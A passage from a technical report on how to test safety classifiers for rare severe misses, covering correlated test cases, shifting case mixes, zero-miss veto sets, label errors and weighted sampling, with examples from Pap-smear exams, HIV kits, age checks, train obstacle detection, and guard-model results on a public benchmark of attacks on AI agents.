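All these calculations treat each severe case as an independent trial. Bishop and Povyakalo list this among the assumptions in IEC 61508, the general safety standard, and explain that a reactor protection system can meet it because engineers reset the system after every shutdown, so one demand does not affect the next. Likewise, a classifier that handles each message separately and no longer learns carries nothing over from one case to the next. When the assumption fails for a classifier, it is usually because the test cases are related to each other.

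Suppose the message service has only 60 genuine severe messages, and a language model rewrites each of them ten ways to produce 600 test cases. The candidate catches them all. If it treats the ten versions of a message alike, the test provides only as much evidence as 60 separate cases, and the upper bound on the miss rate is 4.9 percent instead of 0.5 percent.

Usually the versions are neither identical nor unrelated. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this:

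*effective number of cases* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of versions per original and *ρ* is the correlation between the results for two versions of the same message, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). For the 600 rewritten messages:

| Correlation between versions | Effective cases | Upper bound with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 316 | 0.9% |
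| 0.5 | 109 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 60 | 4.9% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between versions of the same message nearly doubles the bound. If the classifier misses nothing, the tester can't estimate the correlation from its misses. The tester can instead check whether the classifier gives all versions of a message similar scores, but it is safer to count each original message as one test case.

Test cases can also be near-duplicates without any rewriting. Forty people writing about the same flood will use much the same words. Ray's experiments with a working AI agent used 949 episodes per setting, built by pairing 97 ordinary tasks with 35 attack goals, so the same goals recur throughout. Ray noticed a related problem when comparing the agent with and without a safeguard. Both arms used the same pairs, so Ray reran part of the comparison with a test that matches the pairs across arms.

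### When the operating mix changes

The other big assumption is that the test cases resemble what the classifier will meet. Ray's results for Llama Guard 3 8B, a larger relative of the Meta model above, show how much the miss rate can change when they don't. The model missed 15 percent of the violations in a hand-made set of actions by AI agents, but 46 percent of the malicious instructions in a set from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents. The false alarm rates were similar, at 9 and 10 percent. Both sets are small, and with only 35 malicious instructions the true miss rate for the second could be anywhere from about 30 to 62 percent, though even 30 is twice the rate measured on the first. Meta trained the model to recognise harmful content, and Ray's explanation is that this carries over only partly to agents breaking rules, since an instruction to send a file to a stranger,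 for example, contains nothing offensive.

If the tester can sort severe cases into kinds, the damage from a changed mix is calculable. Bishop and Povyakalo derived a bound for a system that has passed a test with no failures and then faces the same kinds of demand in different proportions. At 95 percent confidence their formula is a rule of three for each kind:

*upper bound* = the largest value, over all kinds, of 3 × (*share of the kind in use*) / (*test cases of that kind*)

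At worst, all the candidate's misses fall in the kind that has the fewest test cases relative to its share, so that kind sets the bound. The formula is a slightly pessimistic approximation and needs at least three test cases of that kind.

Suppose 12 of the message service's 598 test cases were voicemail transcripts, about the same as their 2 percent share of severe messages at the time. The service then opens a phone line, and transcripts rise to 12 percent of severe messages. The bound becomes 3 × 0.12 / 12, or 3 percent, which is six times the tolerable rate. The candidate has not changed and still has no misses. It may handle transcripts well, but 12 of them are no longer enough to show that.

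In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests, only 6 of them of the rarest kind, which puts an upper bound of 0.1 percent on its failure rate. If that kind becomes ten percentage points more common, the bound rises about 40-fold, to 4 percent.

Preventing this takes few extra tests if it is planned beforehand. The tester multiplies the total number of tests by the possible increase in the rare kind's share and adds that many cases of that kind. For the voicemails, that is 598 × 0.10, or 60 more transcripts. With 72 voicemail transcripts, the bound returns to 0.5 percent, and the test is only 10 percent larger. In the example with 3,000 tests, adding 300 cases of the rarest kind would limit the bound's rise to a factor of 2.3, whichever kind's share grew. Adding 300 cases of every kind would prevent any rise but make the test 50 percent larger.

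Leaving a kind of severe message out of the test altogether is worse, since the candidate might miss every case of it. If 1 percent of severe messages are in a language the test doesn't include, the bound on the miss rate cannot go below 1 percent, however many English messages the candidate catches.

The method also depends on somebody listing the right kinds of conditions to test. Ladkin describes a program whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. The program did not need location, and the developer had tried to avoid any such dependency. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer anyway, and the software soon stopped working properly. Nobody would have listed GPS jamming as a condition to test.

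### Looking for untested kinds inside the network

Researchers at the University of Bremen have tried to find the kinds by looking at the classifier itself. They work on driverless freight trains, which need a neural network to spot obstacles on the track. A severe miss is an obstacle that the network reports as clear track.

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) first calculate that ordinary sampling would require 367,702 independent images of obstacles to estimate a network's miss rate to within a tenth of a percentage point with 99.9 percent confidence. The calculation uses a miss rate of about 4 percent, which they expect even from a very well trained network.

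A 4 percent miss rate would be far too high for a train with a single detector. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) describes a train with three pairs of detectors. Each pair combines a neural network with conventional image processing and reports an obstacle if either one finds it. The researchers calculate that the three pairs together can stay below one missed obstacle in 10 million hours. As with the detector for "no entry" signs, this relies on the parts failing independently, and the researchers propose a separate statistical test for that independence.

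Peleska and colleagues worry less about the number of test images than about whether the images are independent. A person choosing them will regard a cow, a car and a fallen tree as three different things, but the network may sort images in ways that no person would recognise. A set that looks varied could therefore test the same few parts of the network repeatedly.

Their alternative uses the trained network's internal calculations to group images into classes. Any image in a class can be changed gradually into any other without the network's answer changing on the way, so the network gives the whole class the same answer, right or wrong. The tester draws random batches of images, each large enough to include every known class at least once, and records how often the images fall into classes that the network gets wrong. The estimated miss rate is the combined share of those classes plus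 an allowance for classes that have not turned up yet. To be safe, the researchers count every image in an unseen class as a miss. The variation between batches gives the upper limit.

They also use a strict definition of a correct answer, taken from ANSI/UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. If the network recognises a hat only because there is a face under it, that counts as an error, because the network may miss a hat lying on a table.

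Working out how many images a batch needs is a version of the coupon collector's problem, and Gleirscher and colleagues based an earlier form of the method on it. With 100 equally common classes, it takes about 519 random draws on average to see every class at least once. A single class that makes up a ten-thousandth of the images takes 10,000 draws on average to appear. If a substantial number of images fit no known class, the team retrains the network on a larger set, works out the classes again and restarts the test.

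The researchers are right to worry about independence when people put a collection together by hand, as a railway largely has to because it cannot wait for hundreds of thousands of real obstacles. The worry matters less for the message service. If the service draws its severe messages at random from real traffic, the draws are independent regardless of how the network works internally, and rare kinds of message turn up in proportion to their share, so the ordinary bound already covers them. The Bremen method can only discover classes that appear in the collection of images. If nobody has photographed a fallen tree in fog, the allowance for unseen classes does not include it.

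## Small test sets on which one severe miss means rejection

A hand-picked collection of cases is a poor basis for estimating a miss rate, but it can give good grounds for rejecting a classifier. A *veto set* is a small set of labelled severe cases on which a single miss rejects the candidate. The message service could make one from 100 messages, about a sixth of the 598 it needs to check its limit of 0.5 percent. If it draws the 100 at random from its severe messages, the chance of passing is (1 − miss rate) to the power 100:

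| True miss rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

A candidate that misses 5 percent of severe messages almost never passes. One that misses 1 percent, twice the tolerable rate, passes more than a third of the time. Even if a candidate misses nothing in the test, the upper bound on its miss rate is 3.0 percent, six times the limit. The set can therefore screen out bad candidates, but a pass does not show that a candidate meets the limit. The test also rejects some good candidates, including one in ten of those that miss only 0.1 percent of severe messages.

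If its messages are drawn at random, a veto set is just the first 100 cases of the larger test, which would also stop at the first miss. It is more useful when somebody chooses the cases. Voicemail transcripts make up 2 percent of the service's severe messages, so a random 100 would contain none of them 13 percent of the time, and a candidate that missed every transcript and nothing else would then pass. A chosen set with five transcripts would always expose that candidate. But nobody can convert a clean result on chosen cases into a miss rate in use, because the set doesn't contain each kind of message in the same proportion as real traffic.

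### HIV tests for donated blood

A kit that tests blood for HIV antibodies is also a classifier, and European law sets a veto for it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022), which has applied since July 2024, the manufacturer must try a first-line kit on at least 400 specimens with HIV-1 and at least 100 with HIV-2. The kit must identify all of them as positive. The older rules, as amended by the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/1244* (2019), had the same numbers. (Read literally, the current rule is impossible to fail. It requires the kit to detect all "true positive" specimens, and the regulation defines a true positive as one that the device classifies correctly. It presumably means every specimen known to be positive.)

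The regulation also sets minimum numbers for some kinds of specimen within the 400. Treating each group as a random sample gives these upper bounds after a clean result:

| Specimens | Minimum number | Upper bound with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| HIV-1 | 400 | 0.75% |
| HIV-2 | 100 | 3.0% |
| HIV-1 subtypes other than B | 40 | 7.2% |
| Any one available HIV-1 subtype | 3 | 63% |

Even the 400 HIV-1 specimens would not meet the message service's limit. The three specimens per subtype are meant to identify a kit that misses a whole subtype. A kit that detected half of the infections with a subtype would have a one in eight chance of identifying all three.

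The manufacturer must choose specimens from different stages of infection, and the earliest stage is the hardest because the body has not yet made enough antibodies to detect. The regulation therefore limits which specimens fall under the rule that one miss means rejection. A kit must detect every specimen from the period when antibodies appear, but a specimen counts as one of these only if first-line antibody tests detect it. The manufacturer must also test at least 40 earlier specimens that those tests do not detect, and on these the kit only has to match the state of the art.

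Kits that look for the virus's genetic material are also allowed some misses. The manufacturer tests at least 100 specimens with very little virus in them, and the kit has to detect 99 percent, so it may miss one in 100. Some misses near the limit of what a method can detect are due to chance, so rejecting a kit for a single miss would mostly reflect bad luck.

The limit on false alarms is far looser than the limit on misses. The manufacturer also tests blood from at least 5,000 ordinary donors, and the antibody kit may wrongly flag up to 0.5 percent of them, or 25 in every 5,000.

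### The ten-slide Pap-smear examination

A Pap smear is a slide of cells from the cervix. In most US laboratories, a cytotechnologist, a technician trained to recognise abnormal cells, searches the slide first, and a pathologist makes the final diagnosis if anything looks wrong. Both have to pass an annual examination, which they fail if they make a single severe miss.

Congress ordered the examination in 1988 in response to 1987 newspaper reports that blamed missed cancers on overworked and poorly trained readers. The regulator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), first proposed 20 slides twice a year with a pass mark of 80, then settled in 1992 on ten slides once a year with a pass mark of 90, according to its *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009). Nationwide testing did not begin until 2005 because, CMS says,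 it was difficult to obtain enough slides with agreed diagnoses.

Each set of ten includes at least one slide from each of four categories: unsatisfactory, negative (normal or harmless changes), low-grade lesion, and high-grade lesion or cancer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cytology; gynecologic examinations* gives the points for each answer. These are the scores for the two kinds of slide that matter most here:

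| Slide and examinee | "Unsatisfactory" | "Negative" | "Low-grade" | "High-grade" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative slide, pathologist | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative slide, cytotechnologist | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| High-grade slide, pathologist | 0 | −5 | 5 | 10 |
| High-grade slide, cytotechnologist | 0 | −5 | 10 | 10 |

An examinee who calls a high-grade slide negative and gets the other nine right scores 90 − 5 = 85 and fails. A pathologist who gets nine right but calls a negative slide high-grade, or calls a cancer "unsatisfactory", scores 90 and passes. The leniency toward "unsatisfactory" makes some sense, because in practice that answer brings the patient back for another smear.

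If a test set has only one high-grade lesion, a reader who misses 10 percent of such lesions has a 90 percent chance of avoiding rejection for a severe miss. George Nagy of the New York State Department of Health told a federal advisory committee that ten slides cannot separate competent from incompetent readers. He proposed testing readers on 40 to 60 slides when they enter the profession, with further tests every five to ten years. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee's *Summary Report* (2006) records that he thought it worse to pass an incompetent reader, who then goes on reading patients' slides for another year, than to fail a competent one, who would probably pass the next time.

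The College of American Pathologists published figures on how test length affects pass rates in its magazine, CAP Today (*On cytology PT, CAP enlightens CMS*, 2009). Under a simple rule of at least 90 percent correct, doubling the test from ten slides to 20 nearly halves the chance that a reader who is right about 80 percent of slides passes, from 38 percent to 20 percent. It hardly changes the chance that a reader who is right about 95 percent of slides fails, which falls from 9 percent to 8 percent.

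The College also argued that one wrong slide is more likely to mean bad luck than incompetence. That depends on how many examinees are incompetent. Suppose 95 of 100 examinees miss 1 percent of high-grade lesions, the other five miss 10 percent, and each sees one high-grade slide. The good readers would make 0.95 misses on average and the poor ones 0.5, so good readers would account for about two in three automatic failures. If 20 of the 100 were poor readers, they would account for most of the failures.

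Professional societies also argued, in the Cytology Education and Technology Consortium's *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* (2006), that a missed cancer should lose an examinee no more points than a false alarm. That is harder to accept than their criticism of the test's design, because a false alarm usually leads to an examination and perhaps a biopsy, whereas a missed cancer can go on growing until the next smear. Their objection that the examination forbids readers to consult colleagues, as they would at work, is stronger. Conditions also differ from daily practice, where the regulations allow up to 12.5 slides an hour. Examinees get two hours for ten slides and know that at least one is high-grade.

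First-attempt failure rates have fallen a long way since 2005. The figures up to 2020 come from CMS's *Cytology Proficiency Test Results* (2022) and those for 2025 from CMS's *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics*:

| Year | All examinees | Cytotechnologists | Pathologists working with one | Pathologists working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9% | 7% | 10% | 33% |
| 2010 | 3% | 3% | 3% | 8% |
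| 2015 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| 2020 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 11% |
| 2025 | 3% | 3% | 3% | 16% |

The last column covers few people (183 in 2025, of whom 29 failed). Most of the overall fall came early, as the rate was already down to 4 percent in 2007, according to CMS's *National Cytology Proficiency Test Results*.

Better reading is only one possible reason for the higher pass rates. Some people who failed gave up reading Pap smears instead of trying again. The organisers also removed slides that many examinees got wrong, and examinees learned how the scoring works. The pass rates alone cannot separate these causes, so they are weak evidence that the veto has made patients safer.

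In 2006 the advisory committee recommended a 20-slide test that would deduct ten points for one missed high-grade lesion, so an examinee who got everything else right would still pass. CMS's *Proposals to Improve Cytology Proficiency Testing* (2009) set out a similar plan, under which an examinee would fail automatically only after missing a second lesion. Lane (2011) reports in *In mandated cytology PT, fatal flaws remain* that the plan drew 690 submissions, many asking for continuing education instead of an examination. CMS withdrew the plan (CMS, 2011), and one missed high-grade lesion still means failure.

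### Age checks with no misses allowed

For age checks, Ivrissimtzis and colleagues put the veto into the threshold. Their method never fails a candidate, but one badly misjudged teenager in the test means that more adults have to show ID. In their simulation, they made up the software's estimates by adding a random error to each true age, with a standard deviation of three years. They got these results:

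| Under-age faces | Threshold (years) | Adults aged 25 to 50 wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23.4 | 2.5% |
| 600 | 26.9 | 10.5% |
| 1,500 | 25.1 | 6.1% |

A larger test set should usually raise the threshold, because it has more chances to include a large error. The set of 600 breaks this pattern because of the outlier mentioned earlier. The simulated software was equally good in all three cases, yet it appears to stop four times as many adults when the test set has 600 faces as when it has 60.

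This is partly because the researchers drew a fresh sample for each size. They avoided the problem in a second experiment with real photographs, in which each set contained all the smaller ones. Adding a face to a set can then only raise the threshold or leave it alone, so the larger test is at least as hard for every candidate. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues compared two research algorithms, CORAL-CNN and OR-CNN, each trained three times from different random starting points. Averaged over the three versions, the algorithms stopped these shares of adults aged 25 to 49:

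| Under-age faces | CORAL-CNN | OR-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 31% | 17% |
| 200 | 36% | 34% |
| 600 | 42% | 49% |
| 1,550 | 47% | 77% |

With 60 faces, all three versions of OR-CNN beat all three of CORAL-CNN. With 600 or more, the order is completely reversed. The researchers suggest that OR-CNN may be more prone to very large errors, which are unlikely to appear in a small set. A shop that chose its software by testing on 60 faces would have picked the one that does worse on a strict test.

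### Whether a veto leads to over-flagging

The Pap-smear scoring gives examinees a reason to raise false alarms. A pathologist might be sure of nine slides but unable to decide whether the tenth is normal or high-grade. They will pass either way if they call it high-grade, but will fail if they call it normal and it is high-grade.

To find out whether examinees do this, Crothers, Booth and colleagues (2014), in *False-Positive Papanicolaou (PAP) Test Rates in the College of American Pathologists*, compared 420,079 answers on negative slides. Some date from 2000 to 2005 and come from the College's educational programme, in which mistakes had no official consequences. The rest date from 2006 to 2011, when the College was also running the examination. A false alarm here is a negative slide that the reader called high-grade or cancer:

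| Kind of negative slide | Share of answers, before and under examination | False alarms before | False alarms under examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negative | 50%, 38% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Yeast infection | 15%, 31% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Trichomonas infection | 25%, 22% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Herpes | 5%, 9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Healing tissue | 5%, 0.4% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| All, including two rare kinds | | 1.0% | 0.9% |

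The overall false-alarm rate did not rise, and the researchers found no significant difference between the periods. But the examination had more of the easy yeast slides and very few of the difficult healing-tissue ones. With the pre-2006 mix of slides, the examination's error rates would have produced an overall false-alarm rate of about 1.2 percent instead of 0.9. The rise on ordinary negative slides is statistically clear. The rise on herpes slides is also statistically clear, though the evidence is weaker; early herpes changes can look like a high-grade lesion.

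The pathologists' rate in the study instead fell from 1.2 to 0.8 percent across all negative slides, while the cytotechnologists' rate hardly changed. Most pathologists take the examination on slides that a cytotechnologist has already searched and marked, and they may see the cytotechnologist's answers. The easier mix would also have lowered their rate.

Crothers and colleagues describe an earlier study by Hughes and others that avoids the problem of the mix by following the same slides from the educational programme into the first year of the examination. Both professions called negative slides abnormal more often in the examination than in the educational programme. Misses seem to have fallen at the same time. Examinees called 1 percent of high-grade slides negative in 2006 and 2007, whereas organisers had projected 1.2 to 2.2 percent from the educational programme.

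Ducatman, Bentz and colleagues (2011), in *Gynecologic cytology proficiency testing failures*, studied who failed and why in 37,029 first attempts. Among cytotechnologists, 76 percent of failures were automatic failures for missing a high-grade lesion. Among pathologists who searched their own slides, 64 percent of failures came from false alarms. If those pathologists were raising false alarms to avoid missing a lesion, they raised too many, because a second false alarm puts a pathologist's score below the pass mark of 90.

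Examinations therefore probably make readers slightly more defensive, adding roughly two to four false alarms per 1,000 negative slides. None of these studies followed the readers into their ordinary work, where a false alarm affects a patient and missing a lesion does not mean failing an examination.

A vendor that wants its classifier to pass can lower the threshold until it does. This can cause far more over-flagging than appears in the Pap-smear data. One version of OR-CNN had to stop 91 percent of adults aged 25 to 49 to catch all 1,550 under-age faces. The message service can guard against this by measuring misses and false alarms at the same fixed threshold and rejecting the candidate if either is over its limit. Otherwise a vendor could submit a low threshold for the veto set and install a higher one once staff complain about the false alarms.

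### Choosing the cases

A veto set should contain only cases where a single miss would justify rejecting the classifier. For the message service, these are the cases in its top grade, immediate danger to life.

The variety of the test messages matters more than their number. If the service lists 20 kinds of severe message, such as voicemail transcripts, messages in slang, messages from children and reports about a third person, it can include five of each. A hundred messages about overdoses, all worded much the same way, would leave the other 19 kinds untested. A candidate that misses half the messages of one kind has only a 3 percent chance of catching all five. One that misses a tenth of them has a 59 percent chance, so five messages reliably expose only large weaknesses.

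The test cases should be hard but fair. A case is fair if a competent person with only the information the classifier gets would recognise it as severe. For example, someone might write "thanks for everything, you've all been kind" and attempt suicide an hour later. The text alone does not show the danger, and a service that flagged every such message would flag many ordinary thank-you notes. That message may be worth studying, but it should not decide whether a classifier is rejected.

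Ivrissimtzis and colleagues show how to apply this to photographs. For nine of 215 people recorded as aged 6 to 17, human judges' average guess was over 25. One was the man described earlier, whose recorded age was wrong. Another photograph was grainy and cut off half the face, and the researchers would discard it unless the till's camera takes pictures like that. Four showed features such as sunglasses, make-up, hairstyle or jewellery that can make a child look older or hide their age. Those should stay, because teenagers who want to buy alcohol will use the same tricks. The researchers suggest keeping such faces in a separate set that a tester can add to the regular one for a stricter test, and doing the same with faces that people find too hard to judge.

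This separation is better than deleting the hard cases. The Pap-smear programme's examination used only slides that at least 90 percent of earlier readers had put in the right broad group. This protects examinees from bad slides, but it makes a passing score weak evidence that they can recognise difficult lesions. If the message service removed every message that some past candidate had missed, its veto set would soon reject nobody.

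The vendor must not see the cases in the veto set, because it could train the classifier on all of them, and the result would then look perfect whatever the classifier did on other messages. The Pap-smear organisers told the advisory committee about a milder form of this problem, since an examinee who learns about one slide in advance gains only one answer. One organiser assembled each set by computer from a large stock of slides and saw no security risk in giving examinees feedback. Another did not always change the slides before sending a set to the next laboratory, so feedback on particular slides could have reached the next examinees. The message service can tell a vendor which kind of message its classifier missed without handing over the text. Even that reveals a little about the set, which matters more if the service uses it again.

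### What wrong labels do to a veto set

Good reference labels are hard to get, even from experts. The Pap-smear rules require three pathologists to agree on every slide and a tissue biopsy to confirm each lesion. The professional societies' paper describes an educational programme that made similar checks and then tested its slides on ordinary readers. A slide passed this "field validation" if at least 20 people had answered, at least 90 percent had put it in the right broad group, and the estimate was precise enough. Of the slides labelled high-grade, 9 percent of conventional smears and 17.6 percent of liquid-based ThinPrep slides did not pass. More than half of the slides labelled unsatisfactory did not pass.

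Those percentages show how many cases remain open to dispute after three experts have agreed. They are not label-error rates, because a lesion confirmed by biopsy may be real and still hard to see on the slide. The age-estimation set has one clear clerical error in 215 faces, or about 0.5 percent, and the researchers warn that it may contain smaller age errors that nobody can spot. That one face would have raised the threshold from 29 years to 43.

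Even a low rate of labeling errors can make a veto set unusable. If each label has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, there is a 63 percent chance that a set of 100 messages labeled severe includes at least one harmless message. A perfect classifier would leave that message unflagged and fail. To have a 95 percent chance that all 100 labels are right, the service would need a labeling error rate of about one in 2,000.

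Labelling errors in a veto set also favour classifiers that over-flag, even if no vendor adjusts a threshold. A classifier that flags nearly everything will flag a harmless message mislabelled as severe and pass, while a more accurate one will leave it unflagged and fail.

The opposite error is labelling a severe message harmless. This keeps the message out of the veto set, and a candidate that correctly flags it is scored as raising a false alarm. The error is more likely when an existing classifier supplied the labels. If that classifier and the candidate both fail to recognise some kind of severe message, nobody will notice that the candidate misses it.

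Ivrissimtzis and colleagues count the sensitivity to bad labels as a possible advantage, because it exposes errors that other tests would hide, such as the man whose age was recorded as six. It is an advantage if somebody checks the misses before acting on them, but that leaves open who should check and under what rules.

### Judging a disputed miss

The Pap-smear organisers' procedures for disputed slides favour the examinee. At the College of American Pathologists, only people who score below 90 can appeal. At least three referees review the slide, and CAP Today reports that the appeal succeeds if even one disagrees with the reference label. If three referees each wrongly disagreed with 10 percent of correct labels, independently of one another, 27 percent of appeals against correct labels would succeed. The other national programme pulled the slide after every failure and had it reviewed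 blind, which changed some examinees' results from fail to pass. Organisers also checked the slides whenever a set came back and could remove bad ones, but only a failure triggered the immediate blind review.

European rules for blood tests have a similar gap. When a new kit disagrees with the reference result, the manufacturer must try to resolve the disagreement with other devices, another method, the patient's medical history or a later specimen. These are good checks, but a manufacturer that applies them only to disagreements will miss errors that the kit and the reference share.

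Reviewing only the misses can help the candidate but never hurt it, as with the regrading of messages described earlier. A fairer procedure treats misses and catches alike, and the service has to write it down before the test. For example, the service could appoint three experienced readers who have not seen the veto set. After the test, someone mixes the missed messages with 20 that the candidate caught and 20 harmless ones, and removes any sign of which is which. Each reader grades all the messages independently. If at least two of the three say that a message from the veto set is not severe, the service removes it from the set, whether the candidate missed it or caught it. The service rejects the candidate if any missed message remains in the set.

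Including the caught messages lets the service check the readers. Suppose the candidate missed two messages and the readers remove both. If they also remove six of the 20 it caught, they are using a looser standard than the people who made the set, and the verdict should be *not enough evidence* until the service has sorted out its labels. If they remove none of the 20, the two misses were probably bad cases, and the candidate passes on the remaining 98. The service should also set the cutoff in advance, perhaps at two removals in 20.

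The simpler alternative is to allow one miss as insurance against a bad label. The table compares the chances of passing under three rules for a set of 100 messages in which each label has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. It assumes that the candidate never flags harmless messages, and that the blind readers remove 90 percent of wrongly labelled messages and 5 percent of correctly labelled ones:

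| True miss rate | No miss allowed | One miss allowed | No miss allowed after blind relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 74% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 33% | 70% | 82% |
| 1% | 13% | 41% | 35% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

In every row, relabelling passes more good candidates and fewer bad ones than allowing a miss does. An allowed miss protects a candidate from bad labels only if the set has no more than one, and it can also excuse a failure to flag a person in real danger. Zero tolerance without review rejects the most bad candidates, but with labels like these it would also reject a perfect classifier nearly two times in three, and the managers would probably start overruling it.

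The advantage of relabelling depends on how accurate the readers are. If they wrongly removed 30 percent of correctly labelled messages instead of 5 percent, a candidate with a 5 percent miss rate would pass almost 3 percent of the time, which is more often than if one miss were allowed. The check on caught messages would usually reveal such careless readers, because they would remove about six in 20. Reading about 40 messages three times takes a few hours, and the service needs to do it only when a candidate has missed something.

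## Estimating rare misses with a limited labelling budget

About one message in 1,000 is severe, so a tester who picks messages at random has to label roughly 598,000 to find the 598 severe cases that the message service needs. At a minute each, that takes about 10,000 hours, more than five years' work for one person. The staff who read messages today can't produce the labels during their normal work, because a reference label needs a slower reading, preferably by two people.

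A smaller random sample takes less labelling but gives erratic estimates. A candidate exactly at the limit of 0.5 percent misses 10 of the year's 2 million messages, so a random 200,000 would include one of those misses on average. About 37 percent of the time the sample would contain no misses, and the tester would estimate that the candidate misses nobody. About 37 percent of the time it would contain exactly one, and the estimate would be 10 people. Otherwise it would contain two or more, and the estimate would be at least 20. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) works through a similar case.

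Most of those 200,000 labels would go to obviously harmless messages. The tester can instead give doubtful messages a higher chance of selection, as long as every message has a known chance and the calculation corrects for the unequal chances.

### Sampling by score band

The candidate can score all 2 million messages at almost no cost. The tester sorts them into bands by score and labels a random sample from each band, with a higher sampling rate where misses seem likelier. A message with a one in three chance of selection then stands for three messages, and one with a chance of one in 900 stands for 900. If π is a message's chance of selection,

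*estimated miss rate* = (sum of 1/π over labelled severe cases that the candidate left unflagged) / (sum of 1/π over all labelled severe cases)

Suppose the message service labels 14,200 messages and gets these results:

| Score band | Messages | Labelled | Each label stands for | Severe cases found | Estimated severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22,000 | 2,200 | 10 | 199 | 1,990 |
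| Just below the threshold | 18,000 | 6,000 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Middle | 160,000 | 4,000 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 1,800,000 | 2,000 | 900 | 0 | 0 |

The candidate missed 2 of the 201 severe cases in the sample, or 1 percent. That figure is too high because the tester sampled most heavily just below the threshold. Weighting the cases to correct for this gives an estimate of 6 misses in 1,996 severe cases, or 0.3 percent, which is within the limit.

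Suppose one of the 2,000 labelled messages in the low band had been severe. It would represent 900 missed messages, and the estimate would rise from within the limit to 906 out of 2,896, or 31 percent, which is more than 60 times the limit.

Neither figure is very reliable. If the low band held five severe messages, the sample would include one about once in 180 tests. The estimate would usually be a little low and occasionally far too high, so it would be right only on average. By the rule of three, finding no severe messages among 2,000 labels is compatible with up to 2,700 in the whole band, which is more severe messages than the service expects to receive in a year. The verdict on this candidate is *not enough evidence*.

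The tester would need about 540,000 labels to show that the low band contains at most 10 severe messages, only a tenth fewer than with plain random sampling. Score bands can make an estimate considerably more precise, but they do little to reduce the labels needed for the guarantee when nearly all the messages are in one band and the tester assumes nothing about it.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends bands for measuring how much rule-breaking content a platform's filters miss. It advises spending few labels where violations are very rare or very common, since a small sample estimates those shares well. That advice can mislead when the limit is 10 misses in 2 million, because a tiny share of a huge band is still a lot of people. For a fixed number of labels, the most accurate split gives each band labels in proportion to

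√(messages in the band × severe messages in the band)

Suppose the three unflagged bands really contain 6, 2 and 1 severe messages, from the highest scores to the lowest. The low band should then get 60 percent of the 12,000 labels below the threshold, although messages near the threshold would still be sampled at a much higher rate (about one in 10, compared with one in 250 in the low band). The standard error, which is how far the estimate typically falls from the true count, would be about 20 missed messages, compared with 32 for the split in the table and 38 for random sampling. Since the limit is 10, no split of 12,000 labels can settle whether this candidate meets it.

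Inaccurate confidence scores do not bias the estimated miss rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the scores only divide the items into groups, and that the estimate is valid because the tester samples at random within each group and weights the results by group size. If a candidate classifier gives a desperate message a score near zero, its miss rate becomes harder to estimate, but the estimate is not systematically too low.

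Labelling mistakes are more dangerous in a weighted sample, because the weights multiply them too. If readers wrongly call one harmless message in 10,000 severe, 2,000 labels in the low band have an 18 percent chance of including at least one such mistake, and each would count as 900 misses. Someone should therefore recheck every severe label in a heavily weighted band, under rules fixed in advance.

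*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used this design to check a model that picks out police crash reports involving a pregnant person. The researchers sampled heavily from reports that the model scored between 0.30 and 0.95, and took only 25 from below 0.30. They found one miss, which counted as 4.9 reports after weighting. The weights imply that a miss scored below 0.30 would have counted as nearly 60. The model raised no false alarms among 27 reports without a pregnancy, but the researchers warn that so few reports put only a loose limit on the false alarm rate.

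### Learning where the failures are

Score bands are a simple form of *importance sampling*, in which the tester draws cases from a distribution that favours likely failures and then corrects for having done so. If *P* is a case's probability in ordinary use and *Q* its probability in the test,

*estimated failure rate* = (1/*n*) × sum over the *n* sampled cases of (1 if the case is a failure, otherwise 0) × *P*/*Q*

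The ideal *Q* would draw only failures, each in proportion to how common it is in use. Every draw would then carry the same weight, so one draw would be enough to estimate the failure rate. But building this *Q* requires already knowing that rate. With the *cross-entropy method*, the tester instead tries to approach the ideal *Q* in rounds. In each round, the tester draws a batch, keeps the failures, and shifts *Q* towards the features they share.

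Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied the method to arithmetic questions that language models almost always get right. "Five nines" means 99.999 percent reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Estimating that failure rate by ordinary sampling, with a standard error one-tenth of the rate, takes about 10 million trials. The researchers wrote question templates with interchangeable names and numbers, so each template had about 100,000 versions. They gave three small models each question several times and took the majority answer.

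The failures were concentrated. In one template, 82 percent of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, came from questions containing the fraction 2/7. After ten rounds of adjustment, the sampling distribution drew these questions far more often than others.

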